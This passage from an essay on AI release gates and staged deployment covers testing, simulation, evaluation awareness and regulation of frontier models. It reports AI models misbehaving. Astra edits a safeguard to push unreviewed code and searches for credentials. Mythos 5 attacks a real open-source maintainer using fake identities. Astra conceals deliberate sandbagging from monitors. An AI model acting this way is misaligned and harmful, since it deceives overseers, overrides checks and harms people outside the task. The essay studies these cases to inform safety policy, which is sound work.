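The method was better at finding a new fault than at predicting how often that fault would later occur. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have caught it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. This was the only new form of misalignment the researchers found in ChatGPT over the period. One success is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common and therefore one of the easier faults to find.

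### Coding agents

Chats are easy to replay because a new reply to an old message changes nothing outside the conversation. But a coding agent runs commands, and a replayed command could delete a file that someone still needs. OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the response that each command would have received from the tools.

The simulated tool responses were not very convincing at first. In a trial with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, a judge model compared a real and a simulated version of the same work and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

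OpenAI used the method on GPT-6 Astra before release, with 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redid the last part of each task. Astra had 34 serious flags, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and Sol had 73, so Astra's rate was about 53% lower. In one case, someone asked Astra to release an urgent change from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, and Astra edited it to allow an exception. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, though it improved in most other ways.

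This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on the kind of work OpenAI's engineers do. As OpenAI acknowledges, it is weaker evidence about customers, whose work is different. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier trial, with the judge mistaking it for the real thing 42.6% of the time.

Deployment Simulation has made realistic trials of chatbots fairly easy to run, which removes much of the reason to give chatbots the kind of rigid gates used for turbines. Trials of agents are improving but remain harder, particularly for agents that work in customers' systems. A developer that applies the engineering rule would therefore have looser gates for a new chat model than for the same model with access to a company's servers.

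### What outside testers can learn

Government institutes and independent researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors used older ChatGPT models for free in return for sharing their conversations.

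The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three. In the main study's comparison, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat result is respectable, given that its conversations are two or three years out of date and about two-thirds have at most two user messages. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the WildChat results at close to its real rate.

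It did badly on the six categories of behaviour most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting finished work, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. The public data are therefore inadequate where an outside check would be most valuable. A government that wanted its own strict gate for agents would have to get private data from the developer, pay for a new public collection, or rely on the developer's forecasts about its own product.

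Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check public collections against their private data and report how well the two agree. Outsiders would then know how far to trust their own results, and no one's conversations would be revealed.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave better in a test than in real use.

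OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by showing it records of its own work and asking which of the two each record came from. The model labeled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests. It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.1% for conversations simulated by replaying chats. Many of the mislabeled conversations were people trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork, which do look like tests.

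The rates of test awareness are higher for newer models and for agents. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, where GPT-5.5 had shown it in 27.7%, and in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest setting. Apollo had only three days with the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

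If a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real cases, recognises a share *a* of tests, and behaves well in every test it recognises, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be (1 − *a*)*m*. When *m* is 1% and the model recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 0.5%, which is wrong but still useful. If it recognises 99% of them, the measured rate is 0.01%, well below even a strict limit of 0.1%, so the model would pass.

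This is the worst case, because recognising a test may not change what a model does. When OpenAI left out every coding task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness that the models expressed doesn't explain Astra's better result. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and counts based on its written reasoning would miss that.

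### A realistic test that reached real people

Evaluators can make a test more convincing by making part of it real. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise with an open internet connection, because a human attacker would have one and the institute wanted to measure what the models could really do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

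AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, each of which had to break into a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

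The maintainer refused. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had no connection with the test, helped by warning him about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI found no resulting harm but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The unauthorised activity went on from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring detected it. Staff stopped everything within an hour of the alert.

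AISI had left the connection open on purpose, so no model had to escape from anything. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as the models improved. AISI also set up some runs badly, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. Those mistakes don't fully excuse the model, because it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

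Anthropic had a similar problem by accident. According to Anthropic, Claude was told during tests in an outside company's environment that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July.

Both organisations then lost testing time. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", as CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported, and resumed them by 31 August. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests and could resume most of its work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had added tighter internet controls and live monitoring of tests. A developer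 whose gate required a fresh result from such a test would have had to wait or waive the requirement.

For Astra, AISI built a safer version of the exercise in which other AI models simulated the whole internet, so nobody outside was at risk. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. But Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the attacks in those 60 runs are much less worrying.

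The July incident is a reason not to dismiss them. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported on follow-up experiments in which AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall, and the model often justified itself by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. A model that misbehaves because it believes it is in a test can therefore do the same in the real world if it mistakes a real situation for a test.

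Anthropic also replayed the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, starting from the same point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Such replays are safe and allow a fair comparison between models, but they require a real incident to replay.

### Stricter gates or small real stages?

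Weak tests can support two opposite conclusions about gates. One is that a company that can't test its model properly should be more cautious and demand wider safety margins, longer tests and a clear pass on each one. This is the original engineering argument, and it has some force, because a narrow pass shouldn't be enough if a test might be missing half of a model's faults.

On the other view, a strict limit on an uninformative test is mostly for show. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, since a model that completes a task is able to do it. A model that fails may still be able to do the task in other circumstances. A rigid gate therefore has much better evidence when it blocks a model for showing a dangerous ability than when it lets one through for not showing it.

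Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. If a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones, 2.4% of the released models are dangerous. If the test is unrealistic and catches only 30% of the dangerous models, that share rises to 8.0%, not much better than the 10% with no gate. The company could make the gate stricter, so that it catches 50% of the dangerous models but also stops 30% of the safe ones. The share would fall only to 7.4%, and the gate would stop nine more safe models for each extra dangerous one it catches. Whether nine delays are justified depends on how much harm a dangerous model does, but a better test would achieve more than a stricter gate.

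A small stage of real use is one such test. Its users are real, so there is no artificial setting for the model to recognise, and the company learns how the model fits into customers' work, which no simulation has yet shown well. The company can also use stages to widen what the model may do, not only who may use it. For example, 20 firms might first let an agent read their files and suggest changes, then make changes that a person approves, and only later work alone. However, a small stage can reveal only fairly common faults, and in July, under real conditions, detecting the malicious code depended on a stranger noticing it.

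The second view is more convincing for an ordinary chat model. The model's common faults are mostly reversible, and forecasts of them are decent but too rough to set a fixed limit. A few days of closely monitored use would correct those forecasts, so a rigid pass mark would do little except delay release.

This argument is less convincing for an agent that can break into computers, because the people at risk may never have agreed to take part and a single rare failure could cause serious harm. But a strict limit on how often the agent misbehaves in tests isn't a good answer either, because that is the least trustworthy evidence. The company can be strict about things it can check without relying on the model's good behaviour, such as whether the agent can reach outside systems and whether someone will see an alert in time to stop it. AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident and now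 requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of treating it as normal. If that rule had been in force in July, someone would have had to explain, before the first run began, why Mythos 5 needed an open connection.

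## Technical risk as a reason for rigid gates

Technical risk, in the engineering sense, is the risk that a product won't perform as specified. A new turbine blade, for example, may not survive the heat inside the machine. This risk is a reason for strict gates, because the company wants to know that the blade works before it pays for the tooling to make thousands.

If the blade fails, the company has to redesign it, delivers late and may lose the customer. The other risks in the ten-company study, to sales, schedule and budget, also fall on the company. A company that bears the whole loss has good reason to choose sensible gates without anyone telling it to.

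This definition of risk leaves out much of what could go wrong with a frontier AI model. Suppose a criminal asks a model to break into a hospital's network, and it succeeds. The model has worked as specified, because its developer trained it to find software flaws. By the engineering definition, a model that hacks more reliably even carries less technical risk. The loss from the break-in falls mainly on the hospital and its patients, who may never have dealt with the developer.

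OpenAI prepared for attacks by people who misuse GPT-6 Astra and for damage that the model does without permission. An engineer would recognise only the unauthorised damage as a failure to meet the specification. For AI, technical risk needs a wider meaning that includes harm to other people, whether the model malfunctions or does exactly what its developer trained it to do.

### Probability, severity, detectability and reversibility

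A high probability of failure is not on its own a reason for a rigid gate. If a chatbot gets one sum in 50 wrong, its developer can let a few hundred people use it, collect the mistakes and retrain it.

Severe potential harm justifies spending more money and time on a review. It is also a reason to fix the criteria in advance, because the people who decide on a release can see exactly what they would lose from a month's delay, while the harm to strangers is still hypothetical.

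A pre-release gate suits faults that tests can reveal, such as the ability to write a working attack, while staged release suits faults that appear only in real use. If neither would reveal the fault, passing a test is weak evidence that the model is safe, and the developer has to rely on limiting who can use the model and what it can access.

Reversibility can refer to access or to harm. A developer could cut off a hacker's access to a model within minutes, but that would not undo the theft of medical records the hacker had already taken. Loose gates are tolerable when a company can correct its mistakes later, so irreversible harm is the best reason for strict gates.

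OpenAI's 2025 framework uses several of these ideas to decide which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or there is no feasible way to repair it. The framework requires a believable path to the harm but no estimate of its probability. That is reasonable for events with no track record, but it gives little help in deciding how much delay a danger justifies.

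A rigid gate is easiest to justify when the harm would be severe and irreversible, and tests can detect the ability behind it. Hacking by a frontier model meets all three conditions, and OpenAI had to apply its strictest threshold for the first time in August 2026.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI announced this the next day. A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

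- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

A hardened system has extra protection against attack. The wording sets a high standard but doesn't define "many", so OpenAI's staff had to judge how many systems were enough.

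OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but some of that score may have come from memory. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

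The most convincing evidence came from longer trials in which OpenAI's security experts told Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised the work but gave no hints, and Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

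An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

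OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, although one browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. It was better to risk rating the model too high, because that causes a delay of some weeks and blocks some legitimate work, while too low a rating puts a dangerous model on sale with weaker safeguards.

The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access. It doesn't measure the danger left after safeguards, so OpenAI could rate the model Critical and still release it. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, scored models both before and after safeguards, and allowed deployment only at "medium" risk or below and further development only at "high" or below. That rule was easier for outsiders to understand, although the score still depended on the company's judgement.

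### The delay and the rollout

The first outside customers received Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay without knowing the original launch date.

Not all of the delay came from the rating. The two-week pause in training followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. After 7 August, OpenAI tightened its internal controls on Astra and tested the model's safeguards more heavily. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold because of both the break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the stronger security, but gave no figure.

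*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that only businesses had access to the model on launch day, with the full hacking safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to open it "over the coming days" to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, to software developers, and through Amazon's cloud service. It also planned to extend advanced security work from a few testers to more defenders through Daybreak.

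With a first stage too short for any retraining, OpenAI was relying mainly on the gate.

### Astra's safeguards and the remaining risks

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks meant to get it to hack. On a set of such jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters outside the model had to catch the remaining 8.5%. For accounts that looked risky, OpenAI also switched on a stricter setting in which Astra refuses many requests that could serve either attack or defence.

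OpenAI then attacked the model and its filters together. One part of this automated red-teaming used about 200,000 GPU-hours. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. They could see which filter had blocked a request, so their failure was more informative than an ordinary user's would be.

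Against unauthorised actions by the model itself, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a task. The monitor has gaps:

- It runs alongside the model's work, so Astra can do damage before the monitor intervenes.
- It doesn't cover one of OpenAI's older interfaces for developers, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.
- For some other requests from developers' software, it can raise an alert but can't connect the requests into a full record or stop the task automatically.

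A bigger concern is that Astra can hide what it is doing if someone tells it to. OpenAI instructed the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On a coding test, the same kind of monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably.

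Astra didn't hide anything when OpenAI only told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. It also failed to conceal difficult mathematics inside a coding task, so it probably can't yet carry out a complicated plan without leaving traces. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors. In other tests, Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

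This weakness hardly affects the hacking rating, because Astra demonstrated the ability. It matters more in biology, where OpenAI rated Astra below Critical, and in AI research, where it rated Astra below High, because a model concealing its ability would also score low. A strict gate with those thresholds would have let such a model through.

### An illustration of the costs

A simple calculation can show when a gate is worth more than a stage. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real model.

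Suppose there is a probability *q* that a model has a serious flaw, which would cause a loss *L* if nobody caught it. In a first stage of access, people suffer a share *f* of that loss, and the stage reveals the flaw with probability *d*. A gate's tests reveal it with probability *g*. The stage costs *c* and the gate costs *k*, including the cost of delay. Once the developer finds the flaw, it fixes it and prevents any further loss. The expected losses are:

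- immediate release: *qL*
- stages: *q*[*f* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]*L* + *c*
- a gate: *q*(1 − *g*)*L* + *k*
- a gate, then stages: *q*(1 − *g*)[*f* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]*L* + *c* + *k*

In the formula for stages, people suffer the share *f* of the harm even if the stage reveals the flaw, and the remaining 1 − *f* only if it doesn't.

Let *q* be 0.1, *L* $100 million, *f* 0.02, *d* 0.7 and *g* 0.5, and suppose a stage costs $1 million and a gate costs $2 million. The table also shows what happens if the possible loss is ten times as large, or if the first stage exposes people to all of it.

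| Expected loss, $ million | Original numbers | *L* = 1,000 | *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Stages | 4.14 | 32.4 | 11 |
| A gate | 7 | 52 | 7 |
| A gate, then stages | 4.57 | 18.7 | 8 |

With the original numbers, stages alone are the cheapest choice, because adding a gate would cost $2 million and prevent only about $1.6 million of expected harm. The gate becomes worth adding once the possible loss exceeds about $127 million, and at $1 billion it saves a net of nearly $14 million in expectation. A severe enough possible loss therefore justifies a gate even when a stage works well.

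In this example, a stage is worth including only if it has at least a 10% chance of revealing the flaw. A preview of 100,000 tasks has about that chance of revealing a harm that occurs once in a million tasks, so it would barely be worth running. A gate used on its own needs at least a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If the tests are too unrealistic to reach that threshold, the developer would do better to release the model immediately than to use the gate, and better still to improve the tests.

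The figures for using both hold only if the gate and the stage find flaws independently, which they may not. If the gate catches only flaws that the stage would have caught anyway, and the possible loss is $1 billion, using both costs $33.4 million, slightly more than the $32.4 million for stages alone. A gate that repeats what a preview would soon show mostly adds delay, so gates are most useful when they test for things that early users won't reveal, such as what a determined attacker could do.

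The choice also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the $100 million and outsiders the rest. Its own expected loss is $1 million from immediate release, about $1.3 million with stages and $2.5 million with a gate. The developer would release the model immediately, even though stages would more than halve the total expected loss. An AI developer in this position therefore can't be left to choose its own gates, unlike a turbine maker that bears its own losses.

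### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, *f* is close to 1 because nobody can recall the copies. At *f* = 1, staged release costs $11 million in the example, which is more than immediate release, because the developer pays for a stage that limits nothing. The gate costs $7 million and is the best choice.

A developer can partly avoid this problem by offering the model as a hosted service before publishing it. It can still withdraw the model at that stage, and users will find many of the ordinary faults. But the developer can't learn from hosting what people will do when they can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing.

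A useful gate before publication has to test the model as an attacker would modify it. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version did not reach its High threshold. This is a much better test than counting the original model's refusals, because an attacker would remove those first.

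Whether anyone runs such a test before publication depends largely on the developer, since the US testing framework appears to exclude open-weight models. Outsiders such as METR can assess published weights without the developer's help, but by then they can only warn people.

Irreversible publication isn't always dangerous, and a small model that summarises documents doesn't need the same gate as one that can break into a bank's systems. *L* should count only the extra harm from the new model, which may be very little if people can already download one that is just as good at hacking. In the example, a gate for an open-weight model is worth its $2 million only if the extra loss could exceed $40 million.

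### When learning favours speed

Economists have also asked whether society should adopt AI as a whole slowly and learn about its dangers first. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that a technology's dangers become known over time, however few people use it. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster, which would harm every sector using it, and some of those sectors couldn't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

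In their main example, society starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Their formula implies that the belief falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best policy lets the safest sectors switch to the new technology first and the rest follow later, at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

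If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, a better technology should be adopted more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong. A short wait also gives up less when growth is fast, because so much of the benefit lies in the future. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the value of what they produce.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that people discover harm by using the technology. In its two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of finding the harm without anyone adopting the technology.

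The table applies his model to an example in which full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and the laboratory has a 50% chance of finding a real harm. (These figures come from the payoffs in the model, because two of the formulas printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain slips.)

| Best first-period adoption | 20% belief in harm | 27% belief in harm | 35% belief in harm |
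|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning through use, reversible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learning through use, irreversible | 69% | 45% | 0% |
| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lab learning, irreversible | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning is the clearest reason to adopt a technology quickly when people learn by using it and can stop. If society believes there is a 35% chance of harm, it expects a loss in the first period, but full adoption is still best because it reveals whether the technology is harmful, and society can abandon it if it is. If adoption is irreversible, someone who is fairly optimistic should hold back a little, while someone who is mildly pessimistic should still allow some use in order to learn. If adoption is irreversible and the harm can be found in a laboratory, it is best to wait.

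Each assumption fits some AI risks. OpenAI's experts took less than two days of laboratory work to establish that Astra could break into a browser, so waiting for the test made sense. Public use revealed the flattery in GPT-4o, and OpenAI could withdraw that version, so this example is closer to the case for fast release. OpenAI can withdraw access to Astra too, but the damage from an attack is often irreversible, so the rows for irreversible adoption apply better to its hacking ability. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something, but leave that possibility to later research.

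Neither model gives much guidance on who should decide. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society and bears only part of the harm its product does. The developer can release the product to everyone or first try it on a limited number of users, which they call beta testing. More testers raise the chance of learning something, with diminishing returns.

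The developer tends to test on too many people and to release products when withdrawing them would be better for society. For example, suppose quadrupling the number of testers doubles the chance of learning something. If the ratio of a test's benefit to its risk of harm is half as large for society as for the developer, the best number of testers for society is a quarter of the number the developer would choose.

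Making the developer pay for the damage would solve this if everyone agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much, so it releases the product anyway. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and the developer would have a reason to feign pessimism to lower the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator should either allow immediate release or require a limited trial, followed by a gate at which it approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

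They cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a company holding a trial to learn about risks. It is a weaker example than they suggest, because its main purpose was to give defenders a head start.

Their advice also depends on what they assume developers and regulators believe about the risks. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough on its own, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. If developers and regulators largely agree about the risks, liability can do much to discourage unsafe releases. The more optimistic the developer is, the stronger the case for letting someone else make the final decision.

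In the 2026 model, a trial is valuable only because the regulator can use its results to stop the product later. If a release is irreversible, the best choice is to release the product to everyone when the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise to no one. A regulator would therefore have to decide on open weights before publication, using laboratory evidence or a hosted trial.

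## Other grounds for setting how rigid a gate is

A gate may need to be strict even when integration difficulty and technical risk are low. A chemist can often make a new pill cheaply, and a volunteer can take it the same day, yet no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The gate is strict because a dangerous drug mostly harms people other than its maker, and the harm may take years to appear.

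### Medicines

Thalidomide, an effective sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children whose mothers took it while pregnant. In the US, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence and never approved it. But the company that wanted to sell it had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors to try on patients, and those tablets harmed at least 17 American children. The approval gate kept the drug off the market, and the American injuries came from a stage of early access that hardly anyone supervised. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for both trials and approvals.

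The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict limits on who could prescribe and receive it. So the right decision about a product can depend on who will use it, as it does for a model that finds software flaws.

It seems clearer to treat who pays for a loss as a ground separate from the engineering rule. Two products could be equally hard to test and equally likely to cause a $100 million loss, and still need different gates because only one of the makers would have to pay. A defender of the rule could fit medicines into it, but mostly by redefining its terms. Integration difficulty includes trying a product under realistic conditions, which takes at least nine months if the harm appears at birth, and technical risk would cover the rest if it included harm to other people.

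Drug approval is also more like a series of stages than a single gate. A new drug typically goes to 20–100 people in the first phase of trials, up to several hundred in the second, and 300–3,000 in the third. Even a trial of 3,000 patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so monitoring continues after approval.

Strict drug approval also causes deaths, because some patients die waiting for good drugs. These deaths rarely make the news, unlike deaths caused by bad drugs, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval. This lets it approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a laboratory measurement that probably predicts a benefit, if the company completes further trials. The approval is a conditional pass, and it depends on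 the FDA's power to withdraw the drug.

The comparison supports strict gates more strongly for hacking than for most drugs. A patient accepts a drug's risk in the hope of a cure, while a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model may get no benefit from the model.

### Companies that review their own models

A developer is probably biased towards releasing too early, the opposite of the FDA's bias, and it also writes its own criteria. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasiveness, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI also dropped its low and medium risk levels to concentrate on high and critical, and added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities.

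Those changes don't all point the same way, and there was a case for dropping persuasion. Fortune (2025) noted that persuasive ability isn't necessarily dangerous, since researchers have found that chatbots can get people to question conspiracy theories. But the same revision introduced the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival. The Decoder pointed out that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter.

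Anthropic was more open about the pressure. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Judging by the version numbers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company revised the policy three times in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four times in the next four and a half months. Outsiders can't rely much on a rule that changes every five weeks, even if frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast.

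Competition can push even a careful company to loosen its gate. Take two rivals, each deciding whether to hold its model back for a six-week review, with invented figures for what each expects to lose:

| | The rival reviews | The rival skips the review |
|---|---|---|
| The company reviews | $100 million | $400 million, as customers leave |
| The company skips the review | Nothing | $200 million, from accidents and public anger |

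The company loses less by skipping the review, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both skip it and lose $200 million each, when they would have lost $100 million each if both had reviewed. A rule binding both companies would leave them better off, which helps explain why a company might relax its own policy and ask for legislation in the same year.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also raise standards. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company is trying out a 14-day wait before it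 uses a newly trained frontier model to improve the next generation.

Those choices are costly, but Anthropic can reverse them whenever it likes. Amodei doesn't claim they are enough. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Outside reviewers are at a disadvantage because the developer knows its model best. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's compromise, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for officials to check. The report argues that a law should first produce evidence, because early rules may lock in bad policy while late ones leave people exposed.

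Much then depends on which promises the officials can check. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and OpenAI also keeps its legal framework separate from its main one. A company's legally binding promises may therefore be narrower than its public ones. Competition is a reason why someone other than the developer should control the criteria, and raising the threshold won't help much if the developer can still change it.

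### Who could block a release

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, argues that the US should vet frontier models before release, as it vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. A model that failed would stay off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get early access, and each decision to block or release a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

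OpenAI said during the GPT-5.6 preview that government-controlled access shouldn't become the default. But it also asked for "a repeatable process for future model releases", which is close to Sexton's position, since his main complaint about the Fable 5 order is that nobody could have predicted it. Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto in practice, so a law would only make that veto more orderly. He and OpenAI disagree about whether it should be illegal to release a model that fails the review.

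Sexton concedes that direct government control has drawbacks. Agencies such as the FDA can take years or decades to act, while AI companies release new models every few months. As an example of the delay, he cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A president could also use this control to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

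His alternative is for the government to license private auditors, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill provides for an emergency brake, but it doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether the government should block a model.

Anthropic's position changed during the year. In June, it asked Congress for mandatory independent testing and for government authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). By October, it was circulating a draft bill that would have made that authority hard to use.

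| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Public authorities, under clear procedures |
| What justifies it | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | A risk that society can't accept, or a failure to meet standards that rise with the model's abilities |
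| Who evaluates | Licensed private auditors | Registered evaluators, without licensing | The government or testers it has authorised, plus evaluators inside the company |
| State safety laws | Overrides several | Overrides several, and stops states suspending a model over catastrophic risk | States could go further in most areas |

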